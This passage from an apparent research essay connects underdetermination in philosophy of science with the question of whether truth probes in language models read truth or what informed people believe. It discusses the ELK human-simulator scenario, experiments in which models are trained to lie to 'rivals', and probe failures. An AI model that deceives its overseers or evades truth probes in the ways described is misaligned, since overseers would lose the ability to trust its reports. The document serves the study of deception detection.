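- Therefore nobody has reason to believe a theory rather than its equivalent rivals.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* treats the argument as apparently valid, so the dispute is over whether its premises are true.

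### The search for equivalent rivals

Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed in absolute space, which would exist even if it contained no objects, and he thought that the universe as a whole was at rest in it. In his theory, the position x_i of a body with mass m_i changes according to

m_i · d²x_i/dt² = Σ_j G·m_i·m_j·(x_j − x_i)/|x_j − x_i|³,

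where the sum runs over all the other bodies and G is a constant. Now suppose that the whole universe is drifting at a constant velocity v, which adds vt to every position at time t. The differences x_j − x_i stay the same because both positions shift by the same amount, so the forces on the right stay the same. The accelerations on the left do too, because the second derivative of vt is zero. The drifting universe therefore obeys the same equation, and everyone in it sees the same relative positions and motions. Each value of v gives a different theory, and no observation could choose between them.

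Within Newton's physics this equivalence is permanent, but the theories disagree about very little. Kyle Stanford, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on underdetermination, replies that a Newtonian can decline to make any claim about the absolute velocity of the universe. Newton's beliefs about gravity and the planets would be equally true whatever that velocity is.

John Earman (1993) offered two deeper examples. Newtonian physics can describe gravity either as a force field or as a curvature of space and time. General relativity allows universes that differ in overall shape although no observer in them could discover the difference. Light reaches an observer from only part of the universe, and that part can look the same in each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earman thought a few such cases should make people worry that only a lack of imagination keeps them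 from finding more. Most philosophers of science disagree, because all the convincing examples come from highly mathematical physics and may have little bearing on geology or genetics.

Nelson Goodman's "grue" may seem to provide a rival to any generalization. An emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". Goodman argued that the definition looks contrived only because people are used to the word "green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need to mention the date to define "green".

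The two generalizations are not empirically equivalent, because they make different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, therefore separates grue from the contrastive argument. On a broad reading, grue shows that any past pattern can be extended in many ways, a version of David Hume's problem of how experience can justify predictions at all. It shows that agreement with past observations cannot by itself justify a prediction, but it does not supply the permanent rivals that the contrastive argument needs.

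André Kukla tried to show how to construct an empirically equivalent rival to any theory. In one rival, the theory's observable consequences are true but the theory itself is false. In another, the world follows the theory while someone is observing it and follows a different theory the rest of the time. In a third, powerful beings manipulate people's experience to make the theory appear true. Each rival contradicts the original theory but matches all its observable predictions.

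If these count as rivals, every theory has rivals. But Stanford argues that they merely repeat Descartes's thought that an evil demon might be deceiving him about everything. Such stories cast as much doubt on the belief that there is a table in the room as on the belief in electrons, so they raise no special problem for science. Stanford does not claim to refute them, but he argues that a person who sets them aside in daily life needs some further reason to take them seriously in physics.

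Norton adds that the evidence does not support these rivals as well as it supports the originals. He compares them to a geology in which the world began in 4004 BC with all its fossils already in the ground. This rival geology has the same observable consequences as ordinary geology, but depends on ordinary geology to determine which fossils to expect. The fossils allow geologists to date ancient eras in detail, but nothing about them supports a creation date of 4004 BC over another, such as 8008 BC. So even if the recipes produce equivalent rivals, a defender of the contrastive argument still has to show that the evidence supports them equally.

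### Laudan and Leplin's replies

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin challenged both premises in *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991). Their case against lasting equivalence, which Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, summarizes, starts from three familiar facts:

- What people can observe depends on their knowledge and instruments.
- Deriving a prediction from a theory usually requires auxiliary assumptions, which are further beliefs such as how light travels.
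- Scientists discard some auxiliary assumptions over time and add others.

Two theories that agree on everything observable today may therefore disagree on something observable later. Norton mentions the theory that heat is the motion of tiny particles. Unlike a rival theory without particles, it allowed events that seemed too improbable to matter, such as a kettle freezing over a fire. Physicists later found other observations that could distinguish the two theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Perrin's experiments on Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, with persuading most physicists that atoms exist.

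New auxiliary assumptions can also end the empirical equivalence of theories. If physicists learned that light travels at a fixed speed relative to absolute space, they could compare its speed in different directions and calculate the Earth's absolute velocity. Van Fraassen's versions of Newton's theory would then make different predictions. Nineteenth-century physicists looked for such an effect and did not find it, so whether the versions stayed equivalent depended partly on experimental results.

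Laudan and Leplin concluded that any judgment of equivalence holds only for a particular state of science and may later turn out to be wrong. They accepted that some theories might have lasting equivalents, but thought philosophers had to show this case by case.

In one of his two answers, which Alai reports, Kukla argued in 1996 that when new evidence eliminates a rival, one can always construct others that fit the old and new evidence together. A theory would then always have equivalent rivals, though not always the same ones. This is the curve-fitting argument again, and it too fails to show that the new rivals are as plausible as the original.

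Kukla's other answer was to compare "total sciences", each of which combines a theory with all the auxiliary assumptions that scientists accept. If two total sciences agree on every observation, no further assumptions could separate them. He thought that defenders of Laudan and Leplin now had to show why this version of the argument fails.

Magnus responds that nobody ever chooses between total sciences, because researchers question some beliefs while relying on others. It is also doubtful that a total science exists, since scientists agree completely on very little, and even a single physicist may accept both relativity and quantum mechanics, which are inconsistent. Kukla is right that auxiliary assumptions cannot distinguish between two systems that already include all of them. But he has not produced two complete systems that differ in their main theories, and the familiar examples change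 only one theory.

### Support from evidence that a theory does not predict

Laudan and Leplin also replied that theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of evidence in their favour, because some of a theory's observable consequences are not evidence for it. Singh gives a version of their example, in which 1,000 boys read scripture regularly from the age of seven, and nine years later all of them have reached puberty. This result is consistent with the theory that reading scripture brings on puberty, and would be expected if the theory were true, but it does not support the theory because the boys would have reached puberty anyway.

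Evidence can also support a theory that does not predict it. The theory of continental drift implies both that each region's climate has changed over time and that old rocks containing iron no longer line up with the Earth's magnetic field as they once did. Measurements of the rocks support continental drift, which in turn supports the claim about climate. The measurements therefore indirectly support that claim, even though it implies nothing about magnetism.

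Samir Okasha objected that this reasoning seems to let any statement support any other. It assumes that a statement supports whatever implies it, and that this support passes on to further consequences. If P and Q are unrelated, P would still support "P and Q", which implies P, and would therefore support Q, which follows from "P and Q". Alai repairs the argument by requiring that a statement support only what is strictly needed to imply it. Q is not needed to imply P, so P does not support Q. But deciding what is strictly needed means preferring theories without unnecessary parts, which introduces a standard of simplicity.

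We can use probabilities to describe indirect support without Okasha's assumption. Alai cites Einstein's special relativity and a theory by Hendrik Lorentz that is empirically equivalent to it. In Lorentz's theory, moving clocks slow down and moving rods shrink because they travel through an invisible medium, the ether. Neither theory implies the observed bending of starlight by the Sun or the details of Mercury's orbit. But these observations support general relativity, which supports special relativity.

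To see the size of the effect, suppose that special relativity and Lorentz's theory start out equally probable. General relativity has a probability of 0.5 if special relativity is true and 0 if Lorentz's theory is true. The observations have a probability of 0.9 if general relativity is true and 0.1 if it is false. Their probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 under special relativity and 0.1 under Lorentz's theory. The observations make special relativity five times as probable as Lorentz's theory, although neither theory predicts them by itself.

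A defender of Lorentz could respond by devising an ether theory of gravity with the same predictions as general relativity. If that extension also had a 50% chance of being right given Lorentz's theory, the observations would have a probability of 0.5 under both Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, and the odds would not change. Kukla's argument works only if such an extension always exists and is equally worthy of belief. Laudan and Leplin need only a case in which one theory fits better with the rest of science. They have shown that this is possible, but not that it happens in every case of equivalence.

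### One theory in two notations

Norton thinks the usual examples of empirically equivalent theories are suspect. If physicists exchanged the words "electron" and "molecule" everywhere in their textbooks, the new theory would seem to contradict the old one, but it would be the same theory in different words. He argues that many supposed rivals may be related in a similar way, and that one should suspect this whenever their equivalence is easy to prove.

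He argues that proving two theories agree on all observations requires a manageable description of what each predicts. That description will almost certainly use the theory's central concepts, because the theory would hardly need them if its predictions could be summarized without them. A short proof then has to show that the two theories' concepts correspond. If they correspond completely, the two are probably versions of one theory. If one theory has an extra part, that part makes no difference to the observations and may not represent anything physical.

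Physics has examples of both outcomes. In the 1920s physicists developed two forms of quantum mechanics, one based on matrices and the other on waves, and soon came to regard them as equivalent. With suitable formulations, each translates into the other without loss. Lorentz's theory, by contrast, translates into Einstein's only if one gives up the idea that something is truly at rest in the ether. Most physicists gave it up, as they had given up Newton's absolute rest. Norton discounts Earman's example of gravity as curvature on the same grounds. *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence* supports the general idea with a separate argument that theories that share all their observable consequences must also agree on many theoretical claims.

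Norton doesn't claim to have proved that equivalent theories are always the same theory. Lorentz continued to insist that his theory differed from Einstein's, and he could do so without contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it may not always be possible to remove the extra parts and keep what the rivals share. Removing them also ends the disagreement only under strong assumptions about what gives theoretical claims their meaning. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which is still disputed, gives every particle a definite position at all times, whereas the standard theory usually does not. The two theories make the same predictions in all ordinary circumstances. Some physicists consider the hidden positions superfluous, while Bohm's supporters believe they are real.

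Norton is also less certain about the universes that look the same to every observer, although he thinks the example is too contrived to show much about evidence in real science. His argument is strongest against concluding from a handful of examples that all theories have equivalent rivals. If each example might be one theory in two forms, the examples provide little evidence for the general claim. But his argument cannot rule out distinct theories whose equivalence is too difficult for anyone to prove.

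### Accepting a theory without believing it

Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism allows scientists to use a theory fully without believing all of it. He holds that science aims for empirically adequate theories, meaning that all their claims about observable things and events are true, whether or not anyone has observed them. For him, accepting a theory means believing that it is empirically adequate and committing to work with it. A physicist can accept a theory of electrons and use it to design experiments without having an opinion on whether electrons exist.

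Two empirically equivalent theories are either both adequate or both inadequate, so a constructive empiricist does not need to decide which is true. A scientist might still prefer the simpler one, but van Fraassen treats simplicity as a practical reason for using a theory. He defends constructive empiricism by arguing that empirical adequacy is the least a person has to believe to get the full benefit of a theory. Philosophers often assume that his argument is instead that theories have equivalent rivals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says is a mistake.

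Van Fraassen's position depends on a distinction between what humans can and cannot observe. Jupiter's moons count as observable because a person could travel close enough to see them without a telescope, but no one could ever see an electron. Critics doubt that this difference matters so much. They ask why someone may infer the presence of mice from the signs they leave in a house, but not the existence of electrons from tracks in a cloud chamber. They also point out that predictions about distant or future events go beyond the evidence too, and may be as risky as a belief about electrons.

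Van Fraassen accepts that believing a theory to be empirically adequate is a risk, but a smaller one than believing the whole theory is true. He thinks taking the smaller risk is no reason to take the larger one, because he denies that in matters of belief "one might as well hang for a sheep as a lamb". Most philosophers of science answer that people should believe as much as the evidence supports, and see no reason to stop at empirical adequacy. The two sides disagree about how much risk to take with a belief, and the existence of equivalent theories does not settle this.

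Constructive empiricism offers less help when the underdetermination is transient. If two theories fit all the evidence so far but make different predictions about observable events, at most one of them is empirically adequate. A constructive empiricist, like anyone else, has to choose between them or wait for more evidence.

### Rivals nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford agrees with critics of the contrastive argument that nobody has shown that all theories have empirically equivalent rivals. He thinks scientists should worry instead that a theory may have a rival that fits the present evidence equally well, makes different predictions elsewhere, and has not occurred to anyone. John Stuart Mill had already suggested in the nineteenth century that for any hypothesis there might be a thousand others that people are not equipped to conceive.

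Stanford supports this with the history of science. Aristotle's theory of motion gave way to Descartes's, then to Newton's, and then to present-day theories. The evidence available when each earlier theory was dominant also strongly supported the later ones, but scientists at the time had not conceived of them. Stanford argues that this has happened repeatedly in nearly every field, and that present scientists are probably in the same position.

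These cases are transient, since new evidence eventually favoured the later theory, but Stanford argues that they recur. Whenever scientists ask whether to believe their best theory, there may well be an unimagined alternative that the evidence supports equally well. This gives a reason for doubt without requiring permanent equivalence or an evil demon.

Philip Kitcher argues that scientists need not give up confidence in a theory until someone produces a serious rival. Stanford replies that in the past this would have justified confidence in theories that later turned out to be wrong. Alai is more optimistic, because scientists eventually resolved the historical disputes between equivalent theories. But those disputes were mostly between theories scientists already knew about. Stanford's examples concern periods when scientists saw no serious competitor, so a good record of settling disputes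 between known theories does not rebut his argument.

Stanford accepts that historical evidence of this kind is fallible. Past failures to imagine better theories make similar failures likely now, but they do not show which theories are affected. They also do not show that physicists, who have several centuries of rejected theories to learn from, are as likely to miss a good alternative as Newton's predecessors were.

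## How far the two precedents fit the truth-feature problem

Stanford worries about rivals that nobody has thought of, but people have already described the main rival for truth probes. A probe that seems to read T may read B instead. The table compares this problem with the two precedents. Its column on theories covers only permanent equivalence, the stronger of the two kinds.

| | Underspecified predictors | Permanently equivalent theories | Probes that read T or B |
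|---|---|---|---|
| What are the rivals? | Predictors that the same training pipeline could return | Accounts of the world that contradict each other | Hypotheses about which feature a probe reads |
| What do they agree on? | Average error on held-out data from the training distribution | Every possible observation | The verdict on every checkable statement |
| Can anyone see them disagree? | Yes, by running them on shifted data | No | Yes, by running both probes on uncheckable statements |
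| Can anyone say which is right where they disagree? | Usually, by labelling some of the shifted data | No | Not the available labelers |

### A disagreement without a verdict

Machine-learning engineers can usually find out which predictor is right. Teney and colleagues needed labels for fewer than a thousand images from new hospitals to rank their 12 tumour classifiers, and a pathologist can label images from a new hospital as well as those from a familiar one. The shift from C to U is harder to handle because the same property that puts a statement outside the training distribution also leaves it without a label.

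D'Amour and colleagues connect underspecification with a lack of positivity, the causal-inference term for when some combination of circumstances never occurs in the data. C contains no true statements that well-informed people reject and no false statements that they accept. Engineers can often fill such a gap by collecting the missing combination. To do that here, labelers would have to recognize statements that well-informed people are wrong about, which they have no reliable way to do.

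Researchers can fill the gap by creating the errors themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic mistakes whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They knew both the right answers and the expected mistakes, so they could tell which a probe recovered. Nobody has a similar list of right and wrong answers for the mistakes that today's experts are making.

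Permanently equivalent theories pose a different difficulty, because no observation can ever distinguish them. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a report on a contest for ways to train an honest reporter, describes two worlds that seem equivalent in this way. The diamond is safe in the first, while in the second someone has stolen it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The human simulator gives the same answers in both worlds, but the direct translator's answers differ if the predictor represents the theft. In that case, anyone who ran both reporters on the second world would see their answers conflict.

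The same is true of probes. In the earlier collection of 1,000 statements, someone with both probes could run them on the 100 uncheckable statements and list the 30 on which the probes disagree. The list would show how many verdicts depend on the choice of probe and which statements to investigate, but not which probe reads T. Someone with only one probe could not make this list, and all 100 verdicts might look equally confident.

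This makes the problem more like transient underdetermination, although how well it fits depends on the statement. A clinical trial could show within a few years whether a new drug slows a disease, but the evidence of what a Roman general said to his officers one evening is probably lost. Both examples concern observable events, but U also contains statements about unobservable things, such as what dark matter consists of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earman showed that there is more reason to worry about underdetermination when a hypothesis concerns something unobservable.

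Even a verdict on a separating statement can mislead, because T is only the model's estimate and informed people will sometimes be right where it is wrong. If T is right about four separating statements in five, a verdict that agrees with T multiplies the odds in T's favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4. But one verdict in five will agree with B and divide those odds by 4.

### Whether B is an artificial rival

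B looks like one of the rivals that Kukla constructed by recipe, in which the world follows a theory only while someone is observing it. B matches the truth where people can check and may depart from it elsewhere. It also resembles van Fraassen's empirical adequacy, since well-informed people tend to accept claims that fit everything they have observed. Critics dismiss Kukla's rivals as artificial, and one might hope to dismiss B on the same grounds.

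The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another recipe, which replaces a theory with a list of its observable consequences. It objects that this changes the subject, because the question was which account of nature's hidden workings to believe, and the list is not one. This objection does not apply to T and B, because the competing hypotheses, "this probe reads T" and "this probe reads B", are both accounts of a model's hidden workings. They compete even though a claim about what physicists think about dark matter is not a rival to a claim about dark matter.

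A probe could also read a mixture of T and B. Suppose that the activations carry both equally strongly along perpendicular directions, and that fitting the labels requires a total weight of 2. If training penalizes squared weights, the penalty is 2² = 4 with all the weight on one feature but only 1² + 1² = 2 with a weight of 1 on each, so training would return the mixture. On a separating statement, the two contributions would roughly cancel, and the probe's score would depend mostly on its offset.

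The usual reasons for dismissing artificial rivals apply less well to B. B differs from T only on particular statements in U, so it does not raise the kind of general doubt that led Stanford to set aside stories about evil demons.

Norton objected that an artificial rival depends on the theory it copies. B may depend on T in this way when no text discusses a question. The model might estimate what experts would think by working out the answer and then considering whether they could have found it. But when texts report what experts think, the model can learn their opinion directly and may have to infer the truth from it, in which case T depends on B.

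Goodman argued that "grue" looks contrived only because of the words people are used to. With a language model, researchers can also ask whether the model computes the feature. A grue-like version of truth, which matches the truth until 2028 and reverses it afterwards, would fit every label collected so far. But a linear probe can read it only if the activations already contain it. Computing it would not help a model predict text, whereas computing B would, because writers usually write what they believe.

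Some evidence suggests that models carry features of this general kind. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to classify false claims by whether a historical figure's era accepted or rejected them, and the probe reached 95.2% accuracy. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to that of their truth probe. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.003, closer to zero than the typical value of about 0.023 for two random directions. The truth probe's scores depended very little on what the era believed, averaging −1.10 for the accepted falsehoods, −0.97 for the rejected ones, and 0.41 for truths that the era accepted.

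The accuracy of 95.2% may overstate how well the model represents past opinion. Another language model wrote the two sets of false claims from different instructions, and the instructions for the rejected claims asked for invented events and debunked misconceptions. The probe may have learned to recognize differences of this kind. The experiment also can't separate T from B, because well-informed people today reject both sets of claims. The truth probe's scores would be much the same if it tracked present informed opinion.

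So B is a more serious rival than Kukla's constructions, although it is still unclear whether any model has a standing feature for present informed opinion.

### Agreement in verdicts and agreement in scores

The argument's first premise, P1, requires T and B to give the same yes-or-no answer for every statement in C, but their scores may still differ. Suppose 90 of the 900 checkable statements take some effort to settle. For these, the model assigns a 98% probability to the right answer but only an 80% probability to a well-informed person reaching it. For the other 810, both scores are 98%.

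If we treat the scores as probabilities for the labels, each label on one of the 90 harder statements multiplies the odds in favour of T by 0.98/0.8, or 1.225. A random sample of 40 statements contains four of these on average, which gives a factor of about 2.25. Labels on all 90 would give a factor of more than 80 million, which would settle the choice without any separating statements.

But the difference in scores can also favour B. A model's only evidence for a fact is often that people have written it down. If it assigns a 98% probability to informed people accepting a statement, and a 97% probability to their being right about such statements, it should assign only about 95% to the statement being true. Each correct label then favours B by a factor of 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03.

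Training also removes much of the difference, because a probe can rescale whatever it reads. On the logistic scale, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to 1.39. Tripling the weights raises this to 4.16, or a probability of 0.985. A probe that reads B can therefore become as confident as one that reads T by using larger weights. Since both features separate the labelled statements perfectly, training with no penalty on large weights could bring either probe's error arbitrarily close to zero. With a penalty, training favours whichever feature separates the statements by a wider margin in the activations, which need not be the one that tracks the truth.

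*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise warns that a probe's scores are not necessarily degrees of belief, even when its classifications match the labels.

Christiano and colleagues give an example in which two reporters' probabilities differ greatly although their verdicts agree. Suppose a plan for guarding the vault repeatedly accesses one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt the camera. The predictor accounts for this and assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the vault really stopping the thief. Either would make the diamond look safe, so it has about a 50% chance of looking safe. A human who doesn't understand the memory trick assigns a 1% chance each to tampering and a successful defence.

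The direct translator reports the predictor's figures of 49% and 1%. The human simulator starts from the 50% chance of a reassuring picture and splits it evenly between the two explanations, as the human would, giving each 25%. Both reporters answer no when asked whether the diamond will probably be safe, although the direct translator puts the chance at 1% and the human simulator at 25%. Christiano and colleagues consider using the pattern of such probabilities to detect the human simulator, but they describe how a bad reporter could imitate the right pattern.

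P1 can also fail because the model is mistaken. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out that people can check on a map that the city of Bissau is not in Congo, but the map doesn't show how the model classifies the statement. If the model has the location wrong and predicts that informed people will make the same mistake, a correct label contradicts both T and B and leaves the odds unchanged. If the model can give the textbook answer but its own reasoning leads to a different one, the label favours B. If the model has the right answer but underestimates how many informed people know it, the label favours T.

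P1 is therefore only an approximation. Small departures from it could in principle distinguish T from B even within C, but using them would require knowing their direction in advance, which can't be learned from the labels.

### Labels that repeat a shared mistake

As long as P1 holds and the labels are correct, choosing between T and B is a case of underspecification. Random labeling errors don't change this. If labelers press the wrong key for nine of the 900 checkable statements, T and B both disagree with those nine labels and score 99%.

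Suppose instead that the nine errors are mistakes that well-informed people share, while the model has the right answers. Nobody realizes that those nine statements were never really checkable. T still scores 99%, but B now scores 100%. This is a structural failure, because a procedure that minimizes error on these labels should select B.

Collecting more labels does harm when the labels contain shared mistakes. A random sample of 40 labels has about a one-in-three chance of including at least one of the nine mistaken labels. If noise affects each label independently, then with the earlier 2% allowance for noise, the nine together multiply the odds in favour of B by more than a thousand trillion.

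The boundary between underspecification and structural failure is less sharp in practice. Developers who treat predictors within two percentage points of each other as equally good would still count T as a candidate, and they could choose it for other reasons. But the training program applies no such tolerance and keeps reducing the error where it can.

A mistaken label favors B over T only when well-informed people would make the same mistake. If the labelers believe a popular myth that specialists reject, their label contradicts both T and B and supports a third candidate, a feature for what those particular labelers would say.

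*clarifying what elk is trying to achieve*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the more clearly the labels show human biases, the more likely an AI is to learn to predict human opinion. The post also suggests that predicting opinion may be no simpler than answering correctly, because the AI would have to learn to reason as people do. That difficulty gives less protection against a linear probe that reads B, because the model has already done that reasoning.

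### Truth as ideal belief

The distinction between T and B assumes that a statement can be true even if well-informed people reject it. Some philosophers define truth in a way that seems to rule this out. Charles Sanders Peirce, a nineteenth-century American pragmatist, identified truth with the opinion investigators would agree on if they took inquiry far enough. Hilary Putnam, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy a leading defender of a strong scientific realism in the 1970s, later proposed that a statement is true if people would be justified in accepting it under ideal conditions.

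On either view, ideal inquiry cannot end in a false belief. A model that estimated both the truth of a statement and the verdict of ideal inquirers would be estimating the same thing twice. A single feature could represent both, so there would be no need to choose between them, even in U.

But B tracks what actual well-informed people would judge using the evidence and methods they have now. Informed physicists in 1880 accepted the luminiferous ether. If truth were whatever informed people believed at the time, the ether would have existed then and ceased to exist some decades later. Peirce avoids this result by appealing to inquiry that continues long enough, which allows the physicists' belief to be false because later investigators gave it up. Putnam avoids it by appealing to ideal conditions.

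Better reasoning alone would not close the gap. Someone who reasons perfectly but sees only the video from the vault will reasonably conclude that the diamond is safe if the thief has tampered with the camera well enough. Ideal inquirers would also need better evidence, which they might get by opening the vault. In such cases, a feature that tracked the best conclusion from the evidence people have would still differ from the truth, whether or not truth is what ideal inquirers would believe.

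The logical positivists of the early twentieth century similarly tied meaning to evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that to understand a sentence is to know what would verify it. A claim about a new drug passes this test because people know what a trial would have to show, even if no one has run the trial. The positivists would therefore have considered the claim meaningful even though today's labelers cannot check it.

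These views may still remove some statements from the dispute. Henri Poincaré argued that no fact determines the geometry of physical space. If the measured angles of a huge triangle add up to 180 degrees, space could be flat, with light traveling in straight lines, or curved, with some force deflecting the light. He thought people choose between these descriptions for convenience. If he was right, T has nothing to track in such cases, and a disagreement between two probes about them doesn't show that either is wrong. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* notes that a probe with only two possible outputs will still classify contested or underspecified claims as true or false.

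A follower of Peirce might similarly say that if no possible inquiry could recover the Roman general's words, then perhaps no claim about them is true. A realist would reply that the general said something, whether or not anyone can find out what it was. They have no such disagreement about the drug. Both accept that today's experts could be wrong about it and that a trial could show this, so both have reason to want a probe that reads T instead of B.

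## Experiments in which probes fit the same labels and then disagree

Researchers cannot yet test directly whether a probe reads T or B, but they have built test cases for simpler pairs of labels that agree on the training data but not on later data. They knew the answer to every question they used, so none of these experiments tests a probe on statements in U.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

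Jayabahu designed a game in which a language model's instructions state a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer. In the main version, each prompt also assigns a letter to each value, and the letters change from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting which letter the model will print. There are four kinds of trial:

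| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

For allies, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe on ally trials to predict either one uses the same data and produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between the labels perfect aliasing. For rivals, the two labels are always opposites, so the probe can't be right about both.

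The experiments measure probes by their AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Pick a random trial labelled 1 and a random trial labelled 0. The AUROC is the probability that the trial labelled 1 gets the higher score, counting a tie as half. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. Replacing every label with its opposite swaps the two trials, which turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. On rival trials, therefore,

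AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the secret bit.

On rival trials, a probe's score for truth and its score for the prescribed answer must sum to 1, because the two labels are opposite. Jayabahu confirmed this to within rounding error in 751 measurements, which shows only that the software worked. A supposed truth probe that scores 0.1 on these trials therefore scores 0.9 as a probe for the prescribed answer. The low score doesn't show that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

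The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B. Jayabahu trained it by rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals, until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Jayabahu then fitted one probe on about 350 ally trials and another on 700 trials of both kinds, which is called mixed-context fitting, using the secret bit as the label for both. On about 150 held-out rival trials, the ally-fitted probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer across three separately trained models. The mixed-fitted probe scored 1.000 for all three.

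The secret bit could still be decoded, and the ally-fitted probe ranked the rival trials almost perfectly in reverse. At some earlier layers, however, ally-fitted probes ranked the same trials correctly. The same labels therefore produced a probe for the secret bit at the later layer and something closer to a probe for the prescribed answer at those earlier layers.

The result also depended on which strategy the model learned. Llama-3.1-8B learned to lie consistently to rivals when trained with one step size and batch size, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.056. With other settings, it learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and the probe scored 0.815. Jayabahu looked for a simple rule for predicting when a probe reverses, but neither the rate of lying nor the model's confidence in its answers predicted this across models.

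Mixed fitting does more than reverse the ally-fitted probe. A reversed probe would rank rival trials correctly but ally trials incorrectly. Combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role would not be enough either. In the table, the prescribed answer matches the bit for an ally and is its opposite for a rival, so no weighted sum of answer and role can separate the bits in all four rows. A linear probe that fits all four must use something else in the activations. Jayabahu did not keep the scores on held-out ally trials that would confirm that the mixed-fitted probe works for both roles.

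### Two probes with perfect validation scores

Another of Jayabahu's experiments comes closer to a choice between two candidates. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B, without the reward training, 15 differently worded instructions about lying to rivals. Jayabahu fitted one probe on ally trials under a reference wording and kept it fixed, and also fitted a new probe for each of the other 14 wordings on that wording's ally trials.

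The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe's stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one wording, the new probe and the fixed probe both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so those trials gave no reason to prefer either. On the same rival trials, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

The model's behaviour would not have helped much in predicting the probes' scores. Two of the wordings led it to lie to rivals at nearly the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the probes fitted for them scored 0.998 and 0.080. Keeping a probe fixed is not always safer, either. When Jayabahu moved a mixed-fitted probe to a version of the game in which the model had to work out the bit, its AUROC fell to 0.282, although a probe fitted on the new version reached 1.000.

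The harder version addresses a weakness of the main experiment, where the prompt states the bit and a probe may just read a copy of it. In the harder version, the prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. The model has to compare the numbers to find that the bit is 0. Mixed-fitted probes were at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas they could read a stated bit by layer 4. The delay suggests that they were reading a result the model had computed. But the models did not lie reliably to rivals in this version, so the most striking result, a near-zero score for a model that always lies, holds only when the prompt states the bit.

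The experiments are also limited to one artificial game with one-symbol answers. Mixed fitting used about twice as many examples as ally fitting, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A probe may read information that has little effect on what the model does. When Jayabahu added the mixed-fitted direction to the activations of the model that always lied, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

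The experiment is relevant to the choice between T and B because it shows that a probe can pass every available test and still give reversed outputs elsewhere. It provides little evidence about whether models represent informed belief, since the prescribed answer follows a rule for what to say to a rival. Mixed fitting would require correct labels for statements on which T and B differ, and the labelers do not have those labels.

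### What happens when a probe mixes two directions

Negation gives a simpler example of labels that separate two directions. Earlier researchers had trained truth probes on affirmative statements, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India", and found that they failed when someone inserted the word "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions in the activations. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their approximation is

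activations = topic average + τ·g + τ·s·h.

The general truth direction, g, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction, h, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

Going from a false affirmative statement to a true one changes the activations by 2(g + h). A simple probe that takes the difference between the two averages therefore uses the direction g + h. For negated statements the change is 2(g − h), so the probe's score changes by

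2(g − h)·(g + h) = 2(|g|² − |h|²).

If g and h are equally long, the probe can't separate true from false negated statements on average. If h is longer, the probe tends to rank the false ones above the true ones.

The same calculation applies to T and B if the activations contain one direction for each. On checkable statements the two features change together, so the probe uses the sum of their directions. On a separating statement, one feature raises the probe's score and the other lowers it. The longer direction has the greater effect, and the calculation does not guarantee that this is the truth direction. If the two are equally long, their effects cancel out, as in the earlier example. For other kinds of probe, the outcome also depends on how much the activations vary for unrelated reasons.

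Bürger and colleagues estimated g and h in Llama 3 8B from affirmative and negated statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements. On topics left out of training, g separated true from false with an AUROC close to 1 for both kinds of statement. For h, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They found a similar pair of directions in five other models.

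They then built a classifier from g and a direction for whether a statement is negated. On statements about new topics, it was 93.9% accurate and ordinary logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. They also tested both on 104 clear lies and truthful replies that the model produced in role-play. In one scenario, an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites told the buyer that there were no bugs. The new classifier was 93.8% accurate on these replies and logistic regression 79%, with a standard deviation of 8 points across training samples. As with the predictors that D'Amour and colleagues retrained, the difference did not show up in ordinary test scores.

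Including negated statements rules out probes that depend on h, but g could still be the direction of B, because B is as consistent under negation as T.

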